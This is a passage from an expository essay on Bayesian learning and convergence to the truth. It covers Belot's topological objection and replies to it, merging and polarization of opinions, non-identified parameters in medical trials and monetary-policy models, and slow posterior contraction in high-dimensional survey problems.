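In both examples, someone who knows the agent's probabilities chooses what happens next to make the agent fail. Belot uses the *Banach–Mazur game* to explain how such opponents are closely connected to the topological notion of typicality. Two players take turns adding finite runs of digits, of any length, to a sequence. A set of sequences is typical exactly when the second player can always force the result into it. So Belot's theorem shows that an opponent who regularly gets to choose some of the digits could make the agent fail, but not how often a coin or the weather would do so.

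As the flat prior on a coin's bias showed, a set of the first category can have probability one. Nielsen and Stewart give a simpler case in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*. The sequences in which the long-run share of heads is one half form a set of the first category, because a player could keep adding runs of heads long enough to stop the share from settling there. Anyone who thinks a coin is fair is nevertheless certain that its tosses will form one of these topologically atypical sequences, and there is nothing wrong with that certainty.

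Nielsen and Stewart still think that critics have misread Belot. He needs to claim only that an agent may sometimes reasonably doubt that it will converge, not that agents must give positive probability to every topologically large set. They add that the argument must explain when confidence should follow topology if it is to be fully convincing. The game suggests one answer, that it should when the agent might face such an opponent. An agent watching the weather faces no opponent, so topology alone gives it no reason to change its prior.

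For some questions, the two measures agree. According to *Pride and Probability*, success is both certain and topologically typical for several classes of questions that are close to continuous, which roughly means that enough data nearly fixes the answer.

### Failures of probability zero

As with the infinite die, a subjectivist can answer Belot that an agent whose real opinion gives the failures probability zero has no reason to worry about them. Belot replies that the failures are not far-fetched sceptical scenarios, since the agent sees every digit correctly and keeps learning more. Probability zero also doesn't mean impossible. Every particular infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, yet one of them would have to occur.

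The subjectivist's answer is reasonable for an agent that already has a prior and stands by it, but it can't help an agent choose one. Every candidate prior gives probability zero to its own failures to converge, so that is no reason to prefer one candidate over another. An updateless agent has a similar assurance about its policy, which is the best available according to the prior used to choose it.

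Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that Belot's open-mindedness is less attractive than it sounds. No prior can be open-minded about every question, because a prior can give positive probability to only countably many individual sequences. Closing one's mind early can also be sensible. Suppose an agent gives positive probability to every rational value of a coin's bias and zero to the rest. Once the agent has seen one head and one tail, it is certain that the tosses will never settle into all heads or all tails. No finite run proves this, but someone who thinks the tosses are independent can reasonably conclude it.

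Huttegger also observes that if the prior gives positive probability to every finite run, no finite run can show whether the agent is on a sequence where it succeeds or one where it fails. He therefore uses a version of probability theory in which the failures disappear, because it treats two propositions as the same when the prior gives zero probability to one being true and the other false. He anticipates the objection that this only sweeps the failures "deeper under the carpet", and answers that finite observers could never have told the two kinds of sequence apart.

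That works well for the question about rational numbers. It is less convincing for Bob, who could use his prior to dismiss the true die in the same way, even though his forecasts would lose him money with each series of rolls. The prior determines which differences an agent ignores, so an agent that doubts its prior also has reason to doubt that those differences can be ignored.

*Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger 2022) shows that a Bayesian agent need not be certain it will converge if we use a number system that includes infinitely large numbers. A sequence of fair coin tosses can then be longer than any finite number and still have a last toss. After any finite number of tosses, the agent's probability for heads on the last one is still one half, so it is certain that finite evidence won't bring it close to the truth. Similarly, if a coin will be tossed a million times, the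 first 999,999 tosses won't help someone who thinks it fair to predict the last. Huttegger proves that an agent expects to converge exactly when it thinks that infinitely late evidence would add almost nothing. This better explains when Bayesians are confident, but the judgment still depends on the agent's own prior, and Huttegger notes that two agents may disagree about it.

### Giving up countable additivity

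The convergence theorems assume *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians accept this rule only for finite lists. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, argues that Belot's objection fails against them.

A problem from Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, can show why. A scientist wants to know whether all ravens are black, and assumes that if some aren't, one of these will eventually turn up. Let p be the prior probability that all ravens are black, and let pₙ be the probability that the nth raven is the first that isn't. Countable additivity requires p and all the pₙ to sum to 1. Without it, some probability r can be left over. This probability belongs to the claim that a non-black raven will eventually turn up, but not to its turning up at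 any particular point. After n black ravens,

P(all black | n black ravens) = p / (p + r + pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

As n grows, the terms after r shrink to zero, so the probability rises to 1 if r is zero. But if p is 0.4 and r is 0.2, it rises only to 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The scientist can work this out beforehand, and so assigns a probability of 0.4 to never becoming certain of the truth.

This is the kind of modesty that Belot wants to permit. Elga says that Bayesians who give up countable additivity can accept "even extreme humility", and Huttegger reports Elga's result that such an agent can be certain it will not converge. The drawback is that two such agents' priors can fail to wash out even when they see the same evidence. After the same endless run of black ravens, a second scientist with the same p and an r of 0.04 would end up at 0.91, while the first would end up at 0.67.

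Nielsen and Stewart extend Elga's reply with a theorem. For any prior, there is another that lacks countable additivity, agrees with the first about every finite run of digits, and gives probability one to every topologically typical set. So the agent judging whether a number is rational could be matched with a second agent that accepts exactly the same bets on finite runs of digits but is certain that the first will keep changing its mind forever. (The second agent isn't modest about itself, since it is certain that the number is irrational.) The first agent's confidence in its own success therefore depends not only on its opinions about what it could observe, but also on countable additivity, a rule about infinite lists that no finite data can test.

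### Choosing a prior by where it leads

Lin proposes that convergence should be a requirement on the agent, not a by-product of its other principles. The agent first decides how its posterior ought to behave, then looks for priors that produce that behaviour under conditioning. In the raven problem, Lin considers the requirement that the probability of the true answer approach 1 in every world the background assumption allows. If all ravens are black, the formula shows that p must be above zero and r must be zero to meet this requirement. Countable additivity, at least for this problem, then follows from requiring convergence.

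Avoiding probabilities of zero would not be enough. Some philosophers allow *infinitesimal* probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If p is infinitesimal and each pₙ is 1/2ⁿ, no finite number of black ravens will raise the probability that all ravens are black to one half.

Lin's requirement covers every world that the problem allows, so it doesn't use anyone's prior to measure success. It can therefore give an agent a reason to prefer one prior to another. It is the kind of view about how he ought to learn that Bob needed when he imagined data that would mislead him. Lin counts Freedman's 1963 work as an early example of the approach. Tail-free priors meet a similar requirement for the infinite die, because they converge with probability one under the true die's probabilities, whatever that die is.

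On Belot's problem, though, every prior fails on some sequences, so an agent would have to settle for a weaker requirement. The original requirement also leaves open how large p must be. A scientist who starts with p at one in a trillion satisfies it, but might remain almost certain that some ravens aren't black after seeing a great many black ones.

### What other agents would expect

Diaconis and Freedman offer a way to judge a prior by other agents' probabilities. Their Theorem 3 gives what they call "a subjective equivalent to consistency". For independent draws from a distribution fixed by a parameter θ, a prior is consistent at every θ exactly when an agent with any other prior would be certain that the two agents' opinions will converge.

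If Carol's prior is consistent at every θ, then Dan, whatever his prior, is certain that they will agree. By Doob's theorem, he is certain that his own posterior will concentrate around the true θ, and Carol's will do so too, wherever the truth is. Conversely, if every possible Dan is certain of agreement with Carol, her prior must be consistent at every θ. For each value of θ, there is a possible Dan who is sure from the start that θ has that value and never changes his mind. He can be certain of agreement only if Carol's posterior would concentrate around that value when it is true.

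This gives an agent a good reason to want a consistent prior, because the reason doesn't depend on trusting that prior. If Carol's prior is inconsistent somewhere, some coherent critic expects that data will never correct her. For Bob, that critic is someone who already knows the true die.

"Coming together" has a weaker meaning here than in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. If Dan is certain that a coin's bias is 0.7 and Carol has a flat prior, their forecasts for the next toss will eventually be nearly the same. But Dan is certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly 0.7, while Carol always gives that probability zero, so the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future stays at 1.

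### Bets that both agents expect to win

In *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, Miller and Sanchirico (1996) give a new proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem that shows how strong its condition is. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin's probability of heads is 0.5 and another is certain that it is 0.7. Before each toss, they agree that the first will pay the second $4 on heads and receive $6 on tails. The first agent expects to gain 0.5 × $6 − 0.5 × $4 = $1, and the second expects to gain 0.7 × $4 − 0.3 × $6 = $1.

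Since they can make this bet forever, each is certain of winning an average of a dollar per toss and gives probability zero to the other's winning at that rate. Miller and Sanchirico show that any disagreement that keeps returning, and never shrinks below some fixed size, allows a series of bets like this. No such series can exist if the agents agree about which events have probability zero, but then they must already agree about the limit of every statistic that either is certain will converge. Even a prior that treats every sequence alike fixes such a limit. It is the prior of someone who thinks the coin is fair, and it gives zero probability to any long-run share of heads other than one half.

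Miller and Sanchirico also give an informal reason not to expect agreement. A prior over sequences amounts to a list of forecasts, one for the next toss after each possible history. Suppose we fill in a list at random for each of two agents, with every forecast equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Their forecasts will differ by a third on average, after a million tosses as after one. This makes disagreement typical relative to the probabilities used to fill in the lists. But few people would choose a prior that way, because it makes what an agent expects after one history irrelevant to what it expects after a similar one, so the agent sees no patterns.

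Belot reports two facts that imply a topological version of this result. Every prior over endless sequences gives probability one to some set of the first category, and for any given set of that kind, typical priors give it probability zero. So whatever your prior, typical priors give probability zero to something you are certain of. In the topology used here, two priors are close when they nearly agree about all short runs of data, so agents whose forecasts are now almost identical may still disagree completely about what is possible in the long run.

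### Consensus or polarization

Shared evidence can also move agents' probabilities further apart. In an example that Nielsen and Stewart adapt from earlier work, two agents assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to some claim, and both think that an unrelated coin is fair. Both assign probability one half to a "match", meaning that either the claim is true and the coin lands heads, or the claim is false and the coin lands tails. After they see the coin land heads, one assigns probability 0.1 to a match and the other assigns 0.9, though neither has made a mistake.

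Further evidence might undo such a disagreement, so Nielsen and Stewart also consider what happens in the limit. They keep the assumption that the second agent, Q, thinks possible every finite observation that the first agent, P, does. They drop the stronger assumption of absolute continuity, which also covers events that no finite observation settles. P's prior can then be split as

P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ

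where Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and Pˢ is certain of something to which Q gives probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart prove that P must give probability δ to merging with Q, and probability 1 − δ to *polarization*, in which the total variation distance between their forecasts goes to 1. P can't expect anything in between, such as a permanent distance of 0.6. The theorem uses P's own probabilities throughout, and Q may expect something different.

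δ is one half in the earlier example, where P's prior is uniform over all coin biases and Q's is uniform over only those up to 0.5. Polarization there also keeps the agents' forecasts for the next toss from converging, so it can affect their choices.

But polarization in this sense doesn't always affect what the agents do. Suppose Q has a flat prior over the bias, while P gives a 10 percent probability to the coin being exactly fair and otherwise shares Q's prior. P therefore gives polarization a probability of 0.1. If they see 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, P's probability that the coin is exactly fair rises to 0.74, and the total variation distance between their distributions rises from 0.10 to 0.74. Yet both put the chance of heads on the next toss at exactly one half, and they would value a bet on the next ten tosses almost equally. They disagree about the exact long-run frequency, which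 they can't learn from any finite number of tosses.

You can make it possible to agree with a particular rival later by mixing a little of the rival's prior into your own before the evidence comes in. Suppose each of you gives probability zero to something the other is certain of, but you both give every finite run of observations a positive probability. You could replace your prior with a mixture that gives your old prior a weight of 0.999999 and your rival's a weight of 0.000001. Your rival will then be certain that your forecasts will merge, while you give this only one chance in a million. If your rival is right about the world, your forecasts will move close to your rival's once the evidence favours your rival's prior over your old one by much more than a million to one.

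You can mix the priors of a whole list of rivals into your own, as long as the weights sum to 1. In a similar proposal, both agents consider only sequences from a shared countable list. Miller and Sanchirico object that this doesn't explain how the agents would agree on the list. The same problem arises here, because there are uncountably many possible priors and no mixture can secure absolute continuity for all of them in this way.

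## Parameters that no amount of data can identify

The inconsistent priors of Freedman, Diaconis and Linero failed in problems with infinitely many unknowns. A prior can also fail to wash out in a problem with only three or four unknowns, even if it allows every possible value of each. This happens when a parameter is *non-identified*, meaning that the probability of each possible data set is the same under several of the parameter's values. No amount of data can favour one of those values over another.

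### Patients lost to follow-up

Doctors try a new treatment on a very large number of patients. It succeeds in 40 percent of them and fails in 30 percent, and the doctors lose touch with the remaining 30 percent. If m is the share of the lost patients for whom the treatment succeeded, its overall success rate is

θ = 0.40 + 0.30 × m

Since m could be anything from 0 to 1, θ could be anything from 0.40 to 0.70. Statisticians call this range the *identified set*. Data from another million patients would make the estimates of its endpoints more precise but wouldn't narrow it.

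Two agents study the results. The first has a flat prior for m, Beta(1, 1), so it expects the treatment to have succeeded for half of the lost patients. The second has a Beta(2, 1) prior, which makes high values more likely, and expects two thirds. Neither prior rules out any range of values. The first agent's expected success rate is 0.55 and the second's is 0.60.

The existing treatment succeeds in 58 percent of patients. If the agents want as many successes as possible, the first will keep the existing treatment and the second will adopt the new one, and they will go on disagreeing however many patients join the trial. The second agent's choice produces 300 fewer successes per 10,000 patients if m is one half, and the first agent's choice produces 200 fewer if m is two thirds. The choice affects patients even if nobody records their outcomes, whereas Belot's agent judged whether a number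 was rational, and no bet on the answer could ever pay out.

This is consistent with the convergence theorems. Doob's theorem doesn't cover m, because the data don't identify it. The agents' forecasts do merge, so they come to agree about how many future patients the doctors will record as successes, failures or lost. But the best choice of treatment also depends on something neither agent will observe.

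### The part of the prior that never changes

Let φ stand for everything that affects the probability of the data. In the trial, φ consists of the shares of recorded successes, recorded failures and lost patients. We can split the agent's prior into an opinion about φ and a *conditional prior* p(θ | φ), which is the opinion about θ that the agent would hold if it knew φ exactly. Since the data depend on φ alone, Bayes' rule gives

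p(φ, θ | data) ∝ p(data | φ) × p(φ) × p(θ | φ)

The first two factors combine to form the posterior for φ, and the third stays as it was. Averaging over φ gives the posterior for θ:

p(θ | data) = ∫ p(θ | φ) × p(φ | data) dφ

As data accumulate, the posterior for φ concentrates on the true value, and the posterior for θ approaches the conditional prior at that value. Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, trace this insight to Joseph Kadane in 1974. They show that, in smooth models, the agent's probabilities for θ differ from the conditional prior at the best estimate of φ by at most a constant divided by √n. The conditional prior therefore matters as much after a billion patients as after a thousand. Similarly, an updateless agent's choices keep depending on the prior odds between two branches.

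Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, says there is "no Bayesian free lunch". A Bayesian can always analyse a non-identified model by starting from a prior whose probabilities sum to 1, but for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior. In the trial, m is one of these quantities, so both agents finish with the same opinion of it that they started with.

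Some Bayesians have concluded that identification is not an issue for them, since a proper prior always gives a proper posterior. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) report this view, along with Kadane's remark that "identification is a property of the likelihood function". Kadane's remark is more helpful to an agent choosing a treatment, because it implies that changing the prior would change the agent's answer without making the data more informative about m.

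An agent's opinion of m can change if its prior links m to φ. For example, a third agent might assume that the treatment works as well for lost patients as for the others. Its estimate of m might rise from about 0.5 before the trial to 0.57 afterwards, because the treatment succeeded for 40 of every 70 patients with a recorded outcome. But the trial never tests whether the two groups are alike. This agent also puts the overall success rate at 0.57, so it keeps the existing treatment.

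### Intervals that always miss

Bayesian intervals and confidence intervals no longer match in large samples when a parameter is non-identified. The first agent's posterior for θ is flat between 0.40 and 0.70, so its central 95 percent interval runs from 0.4075 to 0.6925. As Moon and Schorfheide point out, an interval like this can lie strictly inside the identified set. A 95 percent confidence interval must extend slightly beyond the estimated ends of the set, because it has to contain the true value 95 percent of the time, whatever that value is.

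Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, shows that in large samples a Bayesian interval contains the truth either almost always or almost never, depending on the true value. In one example, an agent uses an imperfect test to estimate how common a trait is. The agent knows that the test detects at least 70 percent of people with the trait and clears at least 90 percent of those without it, and has flat priors on both rates above these limits. If the test is positive for 25 percent of people, the trait's true frequency could be anywhere from 16.7 to 35.7 percent.

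Suppose the test detects 73 percent of people with the trait and correctly gives a negative result for 97 percent of those without it. The true frequency is then 0.314, and with enough data the agent's 90 percent interval will almost always contain it. If the two figures are 72 and 98 percent instead, the true frequency is 0.329, and with enough data the interval will almost always miss it. On average, the interval contains the true frequency 90 percent of the time only if we weight the possible truths by the agent's own prior.

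### How much the data add

Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, shows that data can reveal more than the identified set. They can also affect, along with the prior, how an agent spreads its probability over that set. He considers a drug trial in which some people never take the drug and some always take it, whatever they are assigned, while the rest follow their assignment. The trial can't show how the never-takers would have fared with the drug or how the always-takers would have fared without it.

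Suppose that 60 percent of people do as they are told, and that the trial shows only that the drug raises the average chance of recovery by between 0.3 and 0.7. If never-takers make up 35 percent of people and always-takers 5 percent, an agent with flat priors for the two missing quantities gives a probability of 21 percent to an effect above 0.6. If the split is 25 to 15, the probability is 13 percent. This is because an effect near the top of the range requires both missing quantities to be extreme when the split is 25 to 15, but depends almost entirely on the never-takers when it is 35 to 5.

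The trial reveals this split, so the data affect the agent's opinion even when they leave the identified set unchanged. This is consistent with the formula for the posterior, because the agent settles in advance what it would believe about the drug given each possible φ, and the data then show which φ is true.

The extra information is usually slight. In Gustafson's simulations of the drug trial, it typically raised the agent's probability density at the true effect by about 2.4 percent, and in a second example, about genes and the environment, by only 0.3 percent. Using the prior to weight the identified set helped more. In the drug trial, this raised the density at the true effect by about 9 percent compared with spreading probability evenly over the set.

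However, those simulations drew the true values from the agent's own prior. Gustafson also tried drawing the sizes of the three groups from a different distribution, and the benefit persisted. But the trial reveals those sizes anyway. He kept the same flat distribution for the two missing quantities, where the trial could never provide evidence against a wrong prior.

### Signals of uncertain meaning

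Identification can also fail because agents are unsure how to interpret their evidence. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) consider two agents trying to learn whether the world is in state A or B. Both watch the same endless series of signals, each either *a* or *b*. If they know that 70 percent of signals match the state, both agents learn the state, because the long-run share of *a* signals is 0.7 in state A and 0.3 in state B.

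Now suppose they are unsure how accurate the signals are. Let f_A(x) be an agent's prior density for a long-run share of x if the state is A, and let f_B(x) be the same for B. In the limit the agent knows x, and

odds on A = prior odds on A × f_A(x) / f_B(x)

If both densities are positive everywhere, this ratio is finite, so the agent never becomes certain of the state and its prior odds always affect its posterior odds.

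This can matter even when the agents have very little doubt about the signals. Suppose the first agent gives A a probability of one third and is 99.9 percent sure that the signals' accuracy is between 0.695 and 0.705. The second gives A a probability of two thirds and is 99.9 percent sure that the accuracy is between 0.715 and 0.725. Each assigns the remaining 0.1 percent to the possibility that the signals are worthless, in which case the share of signals that are a could be anything in either state. They then watch a series in which 70 percent of the signals are a.

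| Signals seen | First agent's probability of A | Second agent's probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 100,000 | above 0.999 | 0.67 |

After 100 signals, the second agent can't distinguish a share of 70 percent from the 72 percent it expected. After 100,000 it can, and its only remaining explanation is that the signals carry no information about the state, so it returns to its prior. Both agents correctly expect 70 percent of future signals to be a, and more signals won't change either agent's mind about the state.

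Before the first signal, each agent was almost certain that it would learn the state and that the other would not. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that any model in which agents are sure to agree can be changed, by adding an arbitrarily small amount of doubt, into one in which they are almost sure to disagree substantially forever. They also prove that the agents can nearly agree for a long time first, as in the table. Only some kinds of doubt have this effect. In their main family of examples, agreement is fragile if an agent's density falls off slowly with distance from the accuracy it expects, as a power of that distance, but not if it falls off exponentially or faster, as a normal curve does.

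An agent could escape the problem by never doubting its signals, but this would sometimes lead it to absurd conclusions. In an example from the same paper, inspectors look for nuclear residue in a country that may have a secret weapons programme. Finding residue at three sites would be very strong evidence of a programme. If the inspectors found it everywhere, they would sensibly begin to suspect their instruments. An agent that had ruled out faulty instruments would instead only become surer that the programme existed.

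### Setting interest rates

Central banks face an identification problem when they estimate the effects of their own policies. They often use a *vector autoregression*, a model that predicts each of several economic variables from the recent values of all of them. The model's forecast errors mix several kinds of shock, such as changes in demand, supply and the bank's own policy, and the bank has to separate them.

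With two variables and two shocks, the bank can estimate three numbers from the forecast errors, two variances and a covariance. But it needs four, one for each shock's effect on each variable. Economists narrow the possibilities with *sign restrictions*, such as the assumption that an unexpected rise in interest rates doesn't raise inflation. These restrictions usually still leave a range of answers, and studies with different restrictions have disagreed about whether monetary policy shocks explain much of the variation in output and prices.

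In *How Large are Monetary Policy Effects?*, Mountford (2026) shows how much can depend on the prior. His smaller model covers US output, inflation and interest rates from 1980 to 2025 and has eight unknowns, which he must estimate from the six variances and covariances of the forecast errors. With priors taken from an earlier study, he estimates that monetary policy contributed very little to the ups and downs of output and inflation, and that demand drove most changes in interest rates.

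He then adds a prior for one constant, which determines the interest rate the central bank would set if inflation were zero and the economy were running at its potential. Different ways of separating the shocks fit the data about equally well but imply different values for this constant, so the new prior favours some of them over others. With a prior mean of 0.5, policy becomes a major influence on interest rates, especially during the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and the Covid pandemic. It also visibly affects output, but still has little effect on inflation. Mountford chose a positive mean because people generally prefer to have things sooner, which should keep the interest rate above zero in these conditions. This argument from economic theory is reasonable, but 45 years of data had not settled even whether the constant was positive or negative.

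*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) examines how this problem affects a central bank choosing a path for interest rates. The bank's loss grows with the square of the distance between economic variables and their targets. The probability of the data depends only on φ, which here contains the forecasting coefficients and the variances and covariances of the errors. The loss also depends on how the bank divides the errors into shocks. If the restrictions allow several ways of dividing them, the bank's best path depends on a conditional prior that the data never change.

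In a simplified example with invented numbers, a bank wants to lower inflation by one percentage point. It knows only that raising interest rates by one point lowers inflation by β, which is between 0.25 and 1 point. With a squared loss, the best increase in interest rates is E[β] / E[β²]. A bank with a flat prior over the range raises rates by 1.43 points. A bank whose prior density falls steadily from its highest value at 0.25 to zero at 1 expects a weaker effect and raises rates by 1.78 points. No amount of similar data would make the two banks choose the same increase. Kitagawa and Martinalli also derive a rule that guards against the worst value in the range, which would give an increase of 1.6 points here.

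The choice of prior matters less when the restrictions are tight. In *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions*, Read and Zhu (2026) study a model of the oil market with many restrictions, including some about which shocks were at work in particular historical episodes. Their conclusions about the effects of shocks are broadly the same whatever the conditional prior. Restrictions can be very tight, and in an earlier model they cite, only 16 of 5 million random candidates satisfied them all. But an economist who imposes a restriction gives zero probability to everything it excludes, so the conclusions depend less on one part of the prior and more on another. If a restriction is wrong, the conclusions can be wrong even if they barely change with the conditional prior.

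### Finding other data, or reporting the whole range

The best remedy is to collect a different kind of data. If the doctors trace 100 randomly chosen lost patients and learn that the treatment succeeded for 45 of them, the first agent's expected value for m becomes 0.451 and the second's becomes 0.456. Both now put the overall success rate at about 0.54 and keep the existing treatment. Tracing patients lets the agents estimate m from data, as they would the bias of a coin, so the two priors wash out in the usual way.

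Incomplete data can be enough for a decision. Suppose the doctors can trace only two thirds of the lost patients, the treatment succeeded for 45 percent of these, and neither agent changes its opinion about the rest. The overall success rate is then between 0.49 and 0.59. The agents estimate it at 0.54 and 0.557, so they make the same choice although they will always disagree about the rate.

Kitagawa and Martinalli use additional data in their application, in which a policymaker at the start of 2006 chooses US interest rates for the next eight quarters. In one version, they use a historical series that Christina Romer and David Romer published in 2004 to pick out the policy shocks. Their Bayesian rule then recommends considerably higher interest rates than the Federal Reserve actually set. This approach still assumes that the series is unrelated to the other shocks, which someone has to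 defend on other grounds.

If no such data exist, agents can report the whole identified set. The two agents in the treatment example will come to agree that the success rate is between 0.40 and 0.70. That range is enough to choose between the treatments if the existing one succeeds in 35 percent of patients, or in 75 percent. It isn't enough if the existing treatment succeeds in 58 percent, and the agents still have to give patients one of the two. An agent reluctant to commit to one conditional prior could use a set of them, although *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim 2026) shows that its decision may then depend on whether it chooses before or after seeing the data.

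## How slowly the data can overtake the prior

Even when the data can distinguish an agent's hypotheses and its posterior is consistent, the limit theorems don't establish how long the prior will keep mattering. The prior's influence may fade after a few hundred tosses of a coin, but for an unknown function of many variables, this can take more observations than anyone could make.

### Counting the tosses

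Suppose an agent thinks that a coin either is fair or has a 0.6 chance of heads, and gives odds of a million to one that it is fair. In fact the chance is 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. On a logarithmic scale, a head adds 0.182 and a tail subtracts 0.223, so the average gain per toss is

0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.0201

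Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and an agent who considers only this bias and a fair coin starts with odds of a million to one on the fair coin. Each toss shifts the natural log odds toward the truth by about 0.02 on average, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the fair coin from the true one. The log odds start at 13.8 against the truth, so the agent needs about 690 tosses to reach even odds. Luck can change this number considerably, and it takes about 1,400 tosses before the agent has a 97 percent chance of favouring the truth. If someone offers a 55-cent ticket before each toss that pays a dollar on heads, the agent will refuse until it reaches even odds, losing about $34 in expected profit.

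A stronger prior doesn't delay the agent very much, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds. Starting from a billion to one instead of a million to one adds about 340 tosses. The similarity of the hypotheses matters much more. If the true chance of heads is 0.51 and the agent compares that with a fair coin, the average gain is only 0.0002 per toss, and the agent needs about 69,000 tosses to overcome odds of a million to one.

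### Learning a function

If the agent has a smooth prior over all possible biases, its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it needs four times as much data to halve the error. Learning is slower if the unknown is a function, such as the chance of an illness given a person's age, weight and other traits. The speed at which the posterior narrows around the truth is its *contraction rate*. For a function of d traits with smoothness β, the usual rate is

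n^(−β/(2β + d))

where β is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the function.

We can see where this comes from when β is 1, which means the function has a limited slope. If we divide the range of the traits into small cubes with sides of length h, treating the function as constant within each cube causes an error of about h. Each cube contains about n × h^d observations, so chance variation adds an error of about 1/√(n × h^d). Smaller cubes reduce the first error but increase the second, and the best size makes them equal. That size is h = n^(−1/(2 + d)), which is also the size of the error.

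To halve the error, the agent has to multiply its data by 2^(2 + d/β).

| Number of traits | Data needed to halve the error, β = 1 | Data needed to halve the error, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 5.7 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 8 times |
| 10 | 4,096 times | 128 times |
| 20 | 4.2 million times | 4,096 times |

These rates assume a well-chosen prior, and no other method can improve on them for every function of the given smoothness. A non-Bayesian statistician would therefore learn the whole function just as slowly. But the statistician can sometimes learn a single fact about the function quickly when a Bayesian agent can't.

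### A survey with a million cells

Suppose an agent wants to estimate ψ, the share of people who have antibodies to a virus. It sorts people into a million equally common cells by age, job, address and so on. Tests are expensive, so the agent tests each person it samples with probability p, which it chooses for each cell and never sets below some fixed minimum. It doesn't know θ, the share of people with antibodies in each cell. Because the cells are equally common, ψ is the average of θ over all of them.

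James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published this problem in 1997, and Larry Wasserman simplified it to a finite number of cells in 2004. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) discusses a version in which each person's traits are a point in a space with perhaps 100,000 dimensions.

Let the agent start with an independent uniform prior for each cell. One test moves its estimate for that cell from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, a change of 1/6, and leaves every other cell at 1/2. A thousand tests can therefore move its estimate of ψ by at most

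1,000 × (1/6) / 1,000,000 = 0.00017

The agent's estimate of ψ stays within 0.0002 of one half even if every test is positive. The agent meant its prior to express ignorance about each cell, but the independent uncertainties about a million cells average out, so its uncertainty about ψ before the first test has a standard deviation of only 0.0003.

This prior is consistent, so the agent will eventually learn ψ. If 70 percent of people in every cell had antibodies, its estimate would be 0.57 after a million tests spread evenly over the cells, and 0.67 after ten million.

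A statistician can do much better with the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which counts each positive test as 1/p people, where p is the probability that the agent tests that person, and divides the total by the number of people sampled. Each sampled person with antibodies then counts as one person on average.

For example, suppose that half the cells have θ = 0.9 and p = 0.8, and the other half have θ = 0.5 and p = 0.2, so ψ is 0.7. Out of 1,000 people, the agent typically tests 400 from the first half, with 360 positives, and 100 from the second, with 50 positives. The estimate is

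(360/0.8 + 50/0.2) / 1,000 = 0.70

Its standard deviation is about 0.036, however many cells there are. If a booster campaign is worthwhile only when fewer than 60 percent of people have antibodies, the statistician will correctly decide against it, while the Bayesian agent will pay for it. An updateless agent with the same prior would also pay, because the problem has no cross-branch payoffs.

### Why the agent ignores the testing probabilities

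The agent knows every testing probability p, but p multiplies the likelihood of every hypothesis about θ by the same factor, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. If the prior for θ doesn't depend on p either, the agent will draw the same conclusion whatever the values of p were. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, quote Wasserman's verdict that "Bayesians are slaves to the likelihood function."

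*The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of what the agent loses. In the example, p is 3/4 in half of the cells and 1/4 in the rest, in no visible pattern. In one possible world, θ is 5/8 in every cell. In another, θ equals p in each cell, so ψ is 1/2. With far more cells than people, the agent will almost never visit a cell twice. In both worlds it tests half of the people it samples, and 5/8 of the tests are positive. Someone who ignores p can't tell these worlds apart, but the weighted estimator gives about 5/8 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

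Robins and Ritov proved that an estimator can't be *uniformly consistent* if it doesn't use the testing probabilities. That is, no sample size guarantees that such an estimator will be accurate for every possible θ and p.

Using p also has risks. Datta and Polson retell a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu about a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one. A statistician arranges to pick Sambo, who is of average size, with probability 99/100, and otherwise to pick one of the other 49 at random. If the draw selects Sambo, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is only 100/99 of his weight. If it selects Jumbo, the largest, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The possible estimates average out to the true total when weighted by their probabilities, but every one of them is absurdly far from it. The survey avoids this problem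 because it samples many people and never makes p very small.

### Priors that connect the cells

The economist Christopher Sims answered Wasserman by arguing that a Bayesian should use a different prior. As Datta and Polson describe his proposal, the agent divides the cells into groups with similar testing probabilities, assumes that θ and p are unrelated within each group, and learns an average for each group. The antibody survey would have two groups. The agent would estimate averages of about 0.9 and 0.5 from the 400 and 100 tests, and conclude that ψ is about 0.70. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 0.026, so it is more accurate than the weighted estimate.

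Connecting the cells isn't enough if the prior ignores p. In 2010 the statistician Longhai Li proposed a prior in which all the cells share one unknown average, which produces an estimate of ψ very close to the share of positive tests. In Datta and Polson's simulations with 1,000 cells and 100 people, the mean squared error of Li's estimate was about a fifth of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator's when θ ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 and was unrelated to p. But the estimate was too high when θ rose with p. In the antibody survey, 410 of 500 tests are positive, so an agent with Li's prior would put ψ at 0.82 instead of 0.70, and testing a few thousand more people wouldn't correct this.

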